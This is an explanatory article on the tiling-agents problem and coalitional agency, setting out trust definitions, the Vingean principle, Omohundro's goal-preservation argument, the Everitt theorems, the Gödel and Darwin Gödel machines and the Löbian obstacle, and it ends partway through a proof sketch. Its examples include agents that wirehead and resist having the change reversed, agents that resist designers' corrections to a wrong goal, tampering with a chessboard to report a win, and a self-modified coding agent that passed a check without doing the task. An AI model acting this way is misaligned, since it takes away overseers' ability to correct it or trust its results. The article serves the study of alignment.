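# Tiling agents and coalitional agency: can agents grow more capable and keep their values?

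## What it means for an agent to keep its values while changing itself

The tiling-agents problem, in the theory of artificial intelligence and rational choice, is how to design agents that can rewrite themselves or build successors and still pursue their original goals. Most of the interest in it comes from AI safety, because a machine that can improve its own design may go through many versions, and a safeguard in the first version does little good if a later version removes it.

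Suppose a program dispatches delivery vans, and its fixed goal is to maximize the number of parcels delivered on time, minus a penalty for lost ones. Its planner searches through possible routes and picks one, and the program can replace this planner with another that searches a thousand times faster. The new planner will find routes that the old one would have missed, so the program can't vet it by listing its routes in advance and scoring them. Better routes would serve the program's goal, but the planner is also the part that turns the goal into action. The new one might rank routes by distance driven, which happened to go along with punctuality in every test. The program would then become very good at minimizing distance instead of delivering parcels on time, and it would have no reason to switch back, because the new planner would be choosing its actions.

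Becoming more capable makes it harder for an agent to keep its values, because the old planner has difficulty checking a much better one. The better planner also does more damage if its goal is slightly off.

### Agents, policies and utilities

Here, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses O for the set of possible observations and A for the set of actions. A policy is a function π: O → A, a table that gives an action for every possible observation. Memory counts as part of the observation, so a dispatcher that remembers yesterday's traffic jam faces a different observation from one that has forgotten it. Self-modification is an action that changes the agent's later decision-making. For example, installing the new planner at night changes the table's entries for the next morning.

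A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers actions with a higher expected number. For an action a, that expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes s, of the probability of s given a, times the utility of s:

E(u | a) = Σ p(s | a) · u(s)

The probabilities p are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

In these terms, an agent grows more capable and keeps its values when its policy improves and its utility function stays the same. But an observer sees only the policy. If the agent takes a strange new route, it could be a better way to reach the old goal or a good way to reach a new one, and the observer can't tell which from a single route.

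Some invented figures make the stakes plainer. Say the dispatcher scores 80 a day with its old planner and expects 100 from the new planner if that planner serves the same goal. It puts probability q on the planner's serving some other goal, in which case the vans deliver nothing and the score is 0. Switching has expected utility 100(1 − q), which beats 80 as long as q is below 0.2. Now let the faulty planner be powerful enough to empty the depots as well, for a score of −300. Switching then pays only if 100(1 − q) − 300q is more than 80, which requires q below 0.05. In general, if a faithful successor brings a gain g over staying put and an unfaithful one a loss l, the switch pays when

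q < g / (g + l)

Capability can raise both g and l, so it does not settle the decision by itself. An agent that maximizes expected utility will accept some risk of losing its goal if the gain is large enough. The decision therefore depends on q, the only number the agent cannot get just by watching what the new planner will do.

The usual mathematical models of rational action leave this decision out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot model it in full, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it, so she can alter herself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal learner, is an agent of Alexei's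 kind. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable and stands outside the environments it reasons about, so it has no planner to swap. The tiling problem arises for agents like Emmy, who needs to know that as she finds ways to improve herself, she will not modify her original goals in ways she would regret.

### Trust and tiling

The predecessor is the agent that decides on a change, and the successor is the agent that exists afterwards. They may be two machines or the same machine before and after the change. Under Demski and colleagues' definition, the predecessor trusts the successor if, given the opportunity to modify the successor, it does not prefer to. They add that any claim of trust has to specify a set of possible modifications.

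Whether an agent trusts its later self depends on which modifications are considered. The van program doesn't trust its later self with respect to modifications that include a faster planner, since it would install one. It may still trust its later self with respect to changes in the scoring rule, because it expects no gain from a successor that scores routes differently. Trust is easy to achieve when the set of modifications is small enough. If the program can alter only the color of its log files, it will trust nearly any successor. The strength of a theorem that some agent trusts itself therefore depends on the set of changes it covers, which is the first thing to check.

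A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, in itself or its successors. The word comes from the way a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. The set need not include everything about the agent. For example, the planner's speed can lie outside the set and change every week, while the scoring rule lies inside it and stays the same. If an agent can grow more capable and keep its values, the values will be inside the set and the capabilities that grow will be outside it.

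Demski and colleagues doubt, however, that a desirable property can usually tile alone. Suppose someone argues that the scoring rule is safe because the program checks every proposed planner against it before installing one. If a later version could drop the check to save time, the scoring rule would remain in memory but have no effect. The habit of checking must therefore tile too, along with whatever else the argument assumed. For this reason, Demski and colleagues study abstract descriptions of whole agents rather than single safeguards. These descriptions can omit some details, such as the choice of hardware, provided that the hardware runs the software faithfully.

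Trust in this sense doesn't require good goals. A program that aims to lose parcels could trust its successors fully, and its goal could tile as firmly as a benign one. Trust is also different from being unable to interfere. An AI system locked out of its own code might remove its safety constraints as soon as the lock failed. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, describes the people running such a system as effectively in a fight with it, since they must keep denying it the chance to remove those constraints. He therefore wants safeguards that preserve themselves, even in systems whose builders never plan to allow self-modification.

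In the earliest work, an agent's trust in its successor depended on proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes a version in which all the agents share the same axioms, and the first agent trusts its descendants if it can formally prove that whatever they conclude will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to such a proof. Another approach uses expected utility, and the predecessor needs only to judge that interfering with its successor would not make things better.

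### The Vingean principle

On either route, the predecessor has the same problem as the van program, which can't list the new planner's moves. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could have predicted exactly where Deep Blue would move could have played at least as well by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not predict its moves without a machine's help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, generalizes the point to say that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

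As a chess program gets stronger, an observer grows less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. According to LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers were confident in it because they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which justified an abstract belief that the machine was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

That sentence combines two beliefs, one about the program's strength and one about its goal, and the chess example makes them easy to confuse. An equally strong program that aimed to lose would make moves just as hard to foresee, but we should expect it to lose. Knowing that a program is strong justifies confidence in the result only if we also know its goal. In chess the goal is easy to know, because the programmers wrote down what counts as a win and the rules don't change, but for a goal out in the world, knowing it is most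 of the problem.

One reader, commenting on the Arbital entry, objects that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its computations with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, but it would take far longer than any game, so the objection mostly shows that the principle is about agents with limited time to think. An agent with unlimited computation would not face the puzzle of trusting an unpredictable successor, but people could not build such an agent.

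Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded from this fact about prediction that a theory must allow an agent to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict, by reasoning about how that successor decides. Demski and colleagues call this requirement the Vingean principle. In formal work, it means that the predecessor may refer to the successor's actions only in "for every" or "there is" statements, without listing particular actions. For example, it may reason that "every move the successor makes will have passed a certain test, and every move that passes the test serves the goal," but not that "at 8:05 the successor will send van 7 down Mill Road, and that is a good move."

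The requirement applies inside a single mind as well. A chess player who decides to think for another minute does not know what the extra thinking will reveal, or it would be pointless. According to LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, a player able to reflect on its own thinking would not continue if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. Ordinary deliberation therefore already involves some trust in a slightly better-informed successor. The same entry calls an agent reflectively stable when it thinks the way it wants to think.

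The principle also disqualifies some easy results. If the predecessor computes the successor's entire policy and finds it good, it will not want to change that policy, but the successor has added nothing that the predecessor had not already worked out. A tiling theorem of this sort can be valid and still not cover the case that made people care about tiling.

### Four relations of trust

Trust is defined between any two deciders, so they need not be the same machine at two different times. Demski and colleagues name four relations to which they hope tiling theorems will apply.

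The van program is a case of AI trusting AI, where the aim is to preserve whatever safety properties a system starts with. A theorem of this kind would give the conditions under which a system has no motive to remove those properties from itself or from the systems it builds.

For agents in general, tiling becomes a test of rationality. A decision theory is flawed if, by its own standards, it recommends that its followers adopt a different theory. Causal decision theory, under which an agent weighs only what its act will cause, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. An agent following causal decision theory takes both, because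 the contents are already settled, and gets only $1,000. But if the same agent could rewrite itself before the prediction into one that takes only the closed box, causal decision theory would recommend doing so, which means the theory doesn't tile.

How much this counts against a theory is disputed. *Seeking Collaborators* calls tiling a severe requirement that rules out most existing decision theories, but says it matters only to someone who accepts it as a mark of consistency. An environment could also reward agents for abandoning their decision theory, whatever it was, and then every theory would fail the test. The test is informative only where the reward depends on what an agent does and not on how it thinks, and people disagree about whether Newcomb's problem meets that condition.

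When the predecessor is a human and the successor is an AI system, the question of trust becomes the alignment problem. Demski and colleagues ask, if people built AI systems according to a given proposal, "would humans have cause to wish it were otherwise?" They think this relation may be more important than the one between AI systems, because it bears on which properties are worth preserving. In *Abram Demski*, his page on the site of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Demski says his main line of research aims at justified human trust in AI. He wants an argument for safety that states all its assumptions explicitly, and he regards proving absolute safety from no assumptions as impossible.

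When the AI system is the one trusting the human, the definition gives a model of corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it. In the vocabulary of tiling, a corrigible system could interfere with a person's decision to modify it or shut it down, but does not prefer to. Interfering includes encouraging or manipulating the person as well as resisting. This demand is stranger than the others because the more capable party must leave the less capable party's choices alone. *Embedded Agency* describes a smarter successor that must learn and respect the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". An ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world and state its goals.

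Progress on one relation may not carry over to another. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, the clearest open problems concern agents that reason with limited computation. Demski can imagine someone solving that whole area without learning much about when humans should trust AI. Human values are not clearly defined, even to humans, and he suspects the area mainly covers AI systems trusting AI systems whose values are already clearly defined.

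### Agents as coalitions

Coalitional agency, a view that Richard Ngo has developed, treats an agent as made up of subagents, rather than as having the single utility function assumed so far. Subagents are parts with roughly consistent beliefs and goals of their own, which cooperate and compete at every scale. A person, a company, or a human working with an AI system is then a coalition, and the bargain among its members has to survive change. The members may learn, grow stronger at different rates, or revise what they want, and the bargain must still be worth keeping for each of them. *Embedded Agency* gives an example of failure: an agent that wants to save the world creates a subagent that only makes money, and the subagent proposes plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world for more money. *Seeking Collaborators* approaches the same topic through tiling, using the case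 of one AI system that serves several people with different values. Andrew Critch had shown that such a system's policy can be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no one could do better without someone else doing worse. Demski wants more, since a Pareto-optimal outcome may still be a catastrophe for one of the parties.

### The development of the two ideas

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed systems would try to protect their goals from alteration, which suggested that capable agents would do so without being told to. The formal work began a few years later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) modelled agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The paper introduced the term "tiling" and the obstacle from Löb's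 theorem. In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, though he offered no tiling theorem for them.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about smarter versions of itself. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computation, followed in 2016. In 2019, *Embedded Agency* presented the trust problem as one of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of its world.

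The two lines of work overlapped in 2024, when Demski drafted *Understanding Trust* and Ngo was setting out coalitional agency in essays that continued into 2025. Late in 2024, Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he was the only person he knew of who had worked on tiling and still did. He recruited four mentees for the spring of 2025, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his coauthors. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* concern updateless decision theory, which picks the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

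In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he considers an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were known with certainty. In the newer one, every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For 2026, Demski hopes for a formalism in which agency, alignment and corrigibility keep their meaning when an agent's concepts change. He bases that hope mostly on *Condensation*, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts.

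## How self-modification can change an agent's values

An agent that considers changing its goals can judge the change only by its present goals. Steve Omohundro based his 2008 argument for goal preservation on this. Suppose the van program could replace its scoring rule, which counts parcels delivered on time, with one that counts kilometers driven. It would estimate how many parcels would arrive on time after the switch. Its later self would send the vans on long detours and few parcels would arrive on time, so the program would reject the switch. The later self would score those detours highly, but the program doesn't yet count kilometers, so that score doesn't affect its decision. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the argument as the claim that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future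 versions also work toward it. Omohundro concluded that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals.

On this argument, the agent protects its goal only because doing so helps achieve it, and it would give the goal up if that would achieve it better. Suppose a rival firm that can read the program's code offers to carry half its parcels if the program starts giving some weight to the rival's profits. Accepting could be a good deal under the old scoring rule. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo allows that changing goals may occasionally be useful, but an agent that has done so will never want to change back, because it now judges by the new goals. Ngo takes this as a strong reason for agents to be conservative about their goals.

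The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee how its later self will behave, judge that behavior by its present goals, and pick the better option without error. It further assumes that those goals still mean something in the terms the later self uses to describe the world. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the harm depends on which one does.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues built a model of agents that can differ in whether they foresee their later behavior and whether they score it by their present goals. At each step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. It can choose almost any policy or utility function. A real system would have less freedom, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also holds for one with fewer options.

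At each step, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1. Utility received n steps from now counts γⁿ times as much as utility received now, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so the agent's total discounted utility is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The utility function depends only on what happens in the world, so it doesn't reward or penalize self-modification itself.

Let u be the agent's present utility function and u′ the one it is about to install. Let π be its present policy and π′ the policy that will actually choose its actions after the change. The letter h stands for everything that has happened up to and including the present step, and V(h, π) for the value of all later steps if π chooses the actions. The three kinds of agent differ in how they value an action:

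Hedonistic: E[u′(h) + γ · V(h, π)]

Ignorant: E[u(h) + γ · V(h, π)]

Realistic: E[u(h) + γ · V(h, π′)]

A hedonistic agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have when that outcome occurs. An ignorant agent scores outcomes with its present utility function, but it predicts the future as though its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it has just installed a different one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the new policy will actually do.

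Suppose the van program scores 0.8 for each day it delivers and 0 for each day the vans stay in the depot. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, delivering forever is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. One night the program finds that it can replace its scoring rule with one that gives every day a 1. A planner using the new rule has no reason to send the vans out, so suppose it doesn't. The vans go out on the day of the decision whether or not the program replaces its rule.

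| Agent | Value of keeping the rule | Value of installing "always 1" | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps the rule |

The hedonistic program counts 1 for every day, for a total of 10. The ignorant program expects to go on delivering whichever rule it installs, so it values the two options equally and has no reason to prefer either. The realistic program predicts that installing "always 1" would lead to one last day of deliveries and then none. This is the correct assessment by the original rule, which values installing "always 1" at only 0.8.

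Theorem 14 in Everitt and colleagues' paper shows that a hedonistic agent can do no better than always installing a constant utility of 1, because this policy reaches the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ) after any history. They give the example of a chess-playing system that earns reward for winning and sends its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function, and an agent that cares only about surviving in that state could be hard to stop.

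By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent places equal value on two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in how they modify the agent. It therefore has no motive to damage itself or to avoid damage. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and breaks its own computer. An ignorant rover would plan its route as though hitting the rock would not affect its later thinking.

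Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose an agent that has acted optimally so far considers installing a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Every observation has a nonzero probability in this model, so installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the initial one. An optimal agent therefore won't install it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so an installed policy may still choose terribly in situations that should never come up.

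Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which are indifferent to whether they modify themselves. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy. That makes it more useful for safety, because designers want to rule out bad outcomes, and Hibbard's result shows only that a good one is possible.

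Omohundro's drive therefore depends on how the agent computes value, not on intelligence alone. The drive is just as strong when the designers wrote the wrong utility function, so a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they built the agent to revise its utility function as it learns what people want, it may prefer to keep the current version and stop learning. It might also stop trying actions that look inferior, even though trying them protects it from getting stuck with a wrong picture of the world. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic chess player might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report a win.

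A bigger gap is that Theorem 16 does not cover growth in capability. It shows that values can stay fixed in an agent that is already optimal and so has nothing to improve. Thinking takes no time in this model, so even a faster planner would not benefit the agent. The realistic agent also evaluates each possible successor by working out what that successor would do, which the Vingean principle rules out as a basis for an account of trust.

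### When the agent makes mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the same model and made the agent slightly imperfect. They considered four kinds of imperfection:

- An ε-optimizer picks actions whose expected value falls short of the best by at most a small amount ε.
- A misaligned agent optimizes perfectly, but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε.
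- An ignorant agent (in a different sense from Everitt's) optimizes perfectly with slightly wrong probabilities for what it will observe next.
- An impatient agent optimizes perfectly but discounts the future too steeply.

Only the ε-optimizer can get worse and worse by modifying itself. Let the loss at step t be the difference between what the initial policy would collect from that step on and what the policy then in charge will collect. In the worst case the expected loss is

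min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

which grows exponentially until there is nothing left to lose. The reason is simple. An agent at step 1 discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) · δ. It tolerates a shortfall of up to ε, so it may accept any successor for which γ^(t−1) · δ is no more than ε. Dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the bound.

With γ = 0.9, the agent can collect at most 10. Suppose ε is 0.1, or 1 percent of that maximum. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21, 2.4 at step 31 and 6.8 at step 41. From step 45 on, the agent could lose the full 10. Making the agent a better optimizer by halving ε delays this point by only about 7 steps. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and the same 1 percent error, total loss becomes possible only around step 460.

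Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that does about this badly. Its policies form a fixed series in which each one installs the next. Those up to a certain step act well, and the later ones act as badly as possible. A van program built like this would work perfectly for 44 days and then leave the vans in the depot for good. If a day's deliveries earn 1, the plan as valued on day 1 loses only 0.097 out of a possible 10, which is within tolerance, but as valued on day 45 it loses everything. An ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself doesn't decay this way, since it stays within ε of the best choice in every situation it meets.

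Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that little has gone wrong by the agent's own standard on day 1, which discounts later outcomes. The deterioration matters to someone who cares about day 45 as much as day 1 and gave the agent a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. The researchers think designers would usually be in that position. That seems right to me, since few people would want a delivery service to work well for only its first six weeks.

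The other three imperfections cause losses whose size does not depend on t. With γ = 0.9, a misaligned agent whose utility function is off by ε = 0.01 per step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 out of 10. An ignorant agent whose probabilities are off by 0.01 can lose up to 1.65. Impatience can cause a much larger loss: an agent that discounts by 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.95 can lose about 8.5 out of an attainable 20. These agents optimize perfectly, so Theorem 16 applies to them, and their successors keep the slightly wrong utility function or discount factor that the agents started with.

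All of this is worst-case analysis, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decay so fast. They suggest that a model with random errors might give quite different results. Their model also includes nobody who can correct the agent. The bound is an average over what the agent may observe, so a successor could still fail completely after one rare observation, however small ε is. In this model, an agent that knows it is fallible won't necessarily be more reluctant to modify itself, because its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same error.

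Still, any agent that can improve itself has the imperfection that compounds, which is imperfect optimization. If the van program's planner is worth replacing, the program is not yet a perfect optimizer, and it has to use that same planner to choose the replacement.

### When the concepts change

In the cases so far, the utility function stayed meaningful even when the agent had an incentive to replace it. An agent can also lose its goal by learning something. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which it calculates from the motions of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. The new model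 doesn't supply the atomic motions that the old function needs as input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, in which the agent has replaced its ontology and its original goal may not be well defined in the new one.

Theorem 16 does not capture this because its utility functions take sequences of actions and observations as input, and the form of those sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. De Blanc considers defining goals this way and finds it unsatisfactory. An agent's builders care about what happens in the world, and a signal the agent receives is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

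De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. A function U gives a utility to each state of the old ontology, O₀, and a function φ maps each state of the new ontology, O₁, to the states of O₀ that it most resembles. The agent can then score a new state by applying φ first and U second. φ can give probabilities, since a new state may resemble several old ones. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, both about how states change after each action and about what the agent will observe. This method uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states.

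In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. It matches the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, matches the new second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and splits the middle cell about evenly between those two old cells. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

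The outcome looks less natural if we change the goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give it 1 for the second cell and about 0.5 for the middle one, even though the original goal had no partial satisfaction. The goal of standing at the right end is also ambiguous, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same cell in the four-cell corridor but different cells in the five-cell one. A utility function that gave 1 to the last of four cells doesn't determine which of these the agent was supposed to want. De Blanc allows, as a stretch, that the agent might stand one step short of the end.

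Here "keep the same utility function" no longer has a definite meaning, because a function is partly defined by the set of things it applies to, and that set has changed. Many functions on the new set agree with the old one wherever the two can be compared, but differ from one another elsewhere. Omohundro's argument gives no way to choose among them, because it has the agent judge by its present goals, and the agent can't apply those goals to the new set until it has translated them. De Blanc's method selects one using a standard of predictive similarity that he chose himself. He calls the method ad hoc, and it works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical when they are large.

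Ngo's example in *Coalitional agency* is harder because the new ontology has nothing close to the old goal. A medieval theist wants above all for his soul to go to heaven rather than hell. As he becomes smarter, he concludes that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. Ngo thinks it would be sensible for the man to drop the goal or adapt it reasonably, for example by trying to avoid torture while alive. If the goal were completely fixed, the man would have to act on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God existed, and rebuild much of his old worldview just to state what he wanted.

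One could argue that the theist's utility function survives his loss of belief. It still assigns a high value to worlds in which his soul reaches heaven, but he now believes he isn't in such a world, so every action scores the same. This is consistent, but the goal then either offers him no guidance or makes his choices depend on whatever tiny probability he still gives to heaven. Most people who lost such a belief would regard neither as a faithful continuation of what they had cared about. Ngo expects agents to trade off loyalty to old goals against the convenience of tidier ones. A similar problem of translating goals arises between people and AI systems that don't share their concepts.

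### Screening changes by proof

An agent that can't rely on its own judgment of each change could subject every change to a fixed test. The strictest such test is in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program acts in the world, and another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and the possible behavior of its environment.

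The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the code and tries to prove that executing a given rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the rewrite is executed and may replace all of the code, including the searcher.

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber proves that this keeps it from accepting an improvement when waiting for a better one would be worthwhile, because the utility of continuing to search already includes every better rewrite the searcher would find later. He also argues that later rewrites can't undo the benefit of the first, because a proof that the first is useful has to take its effect on all the others into account.

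The machine may even change its utility function, provided that the new function is provably better according to the old one. This turns Omohundro's argument into a rule. Unlike Theorem 16, the rule also allows capability to grow. The machine only needs to prove which option has higher utility, without calculating the exact utility of a rewrite. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine may easily prove that the speedup is worth the short time it takes to install, without predicting what the faster searcher will discover.

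However, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time and memory on many that do have proofs. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being consistent and on the accuracy of the description of the environment that somebody wrote into them. A program may also be unable to prove enough about a successor that itself relies on proofs, a problem that attempts to verify rewrites have run into repeatedly.

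The rule also does not protect intelligence for its own sake. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, and there the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. That rewrite would be faithful by the machine's own standard, but the machine could no longer check any further rewrites.

### Screening changes by test

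For years nobody had a practical version of this machine, until Zhang, Hu and colleagues built one (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) by replacing the proof with an experiment. They argue that for most changes, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. For example, adding a new testing tool to a program that writes code can confuse the program's language model if the model learned to work with a different tool, even when the addition seems certain to help.

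The system starts with a single coding agent, made of ordinary code wrapped around a large language model that stays the same. It keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it each round, favoring agents with high scores and few children. The parent examines the logs of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code to produce a child. The system then tests the child on coding tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

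After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20.0 percent to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 percent to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 percent to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected when a search picks the top scorer on a limited number of tasks. The winning agents had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to make several attempts and choose the best.

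The gains also appeared with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model used in the search with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. Self-modification mattered too. In a comparison run, the initial agent made all the changes and never became better at making them, and progress soon tapered off. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent. A Gödel machine could have made such a change only with a proof that it would lead to improvement later.

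*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, as guiding its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's theorem, which also counts the effect of a rewrite on later rewrites. Two other systems, the earlier Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents, let the agent edit even the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

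A coding benchmark measures whether an agent can produce code that passes certain tests, so it doesn't show what the agent would do on other tasks or whether it still respects limits that the benchmark's tasks don't involve. Two agents with different goals can earn the same score if solving the tasks serves both goals. In the dispatcher's decision, where switching is worthwhile if q < g/(g + l), a benchmark provides an estimate of the gain g but gives almost no information about q, the probability that the new planner serves some other goal. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment. They found no sign of harmful behavior in the agents, but they reported that one variant satisfied a check without doing what the check was meant to test.

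The Darwin Gödel Machine kept pursuing the same objective because its agents couldn't change the language model, which was frozen, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which lay outside their code. The agents therefore grew more capable under a fixed standard, but the run doesn't show that they would have kept the standard if they had been able to change it. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This would preserve the standard as long as the agent couldn't alter the component, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason of its own to keep the standard.

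## Trust by proof and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

If an agent could prove that a successor would serve its goal, it would have its own reason to build that successor, and nobody would need to freeze part of its code. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built their model of self-modification around this idea in a draft paper on tiling agents, which MIRI released in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). Their agent takes an action, including building a successor, only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action achieves its goal. In the simplest version of the model, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 prevents the agent from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

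### Formal systems and provability

A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules, so a computer can check it mechanically. Peano arithmetic is a formal system for the natural numbers, and ZFC, the usual form of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Below, T is any formal system that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list.

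A system is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. If the van program's system has the axiom "van 7 has a full tank" when the tank is empty, the system is unsound but may still be consistent.

Arithmetic can describe proofs because we can encode any statement, or any list of statements, as a number, much as a computer stores text. "This list is a proof of that statement" then becomes a claim about two numbers. Logicians use this to write, inside T, a formula that holds for exactly the statements T can prove. They call this formula a provability predicate and write □φ for "T proves φ".

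If φ is "every van will be back by six", then φ is about vans, while □φ is about whether a proof of φ in T, which is a finite list of symbols, exists. The implication □φ → φ means that if T proves the vans will be back by six, then they will be. T is sound when this implication is true for every φ. The obstacle is that T itself can prove very few of these implications.

### Approving a successor that acts on proofs

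Let Good(b) be the statement that action b achieves the goal. The agent takes b only if it has found a proof in T of Good(b). If it finds no proof for any action, it does nothing, which is harmless in this model.

Suppose the van program works this way and considers building a successor that searches for proofs a thousand times faster. The successor will use the same system T and the same rule for acting. Before building it, the predecessor has to prove that the successor's actions will achieve the goal, and the natural argument goes like this:

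1. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then □Good(b).
2. For every action b, if □Good(b), then Good(b).
3. Therefore, for every action b, if the successor takes b, then Good(b).

The predecessor can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, which sends out a van only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by elementary logic. That leaves line 2, which claims that T is sound about the successor's actions.

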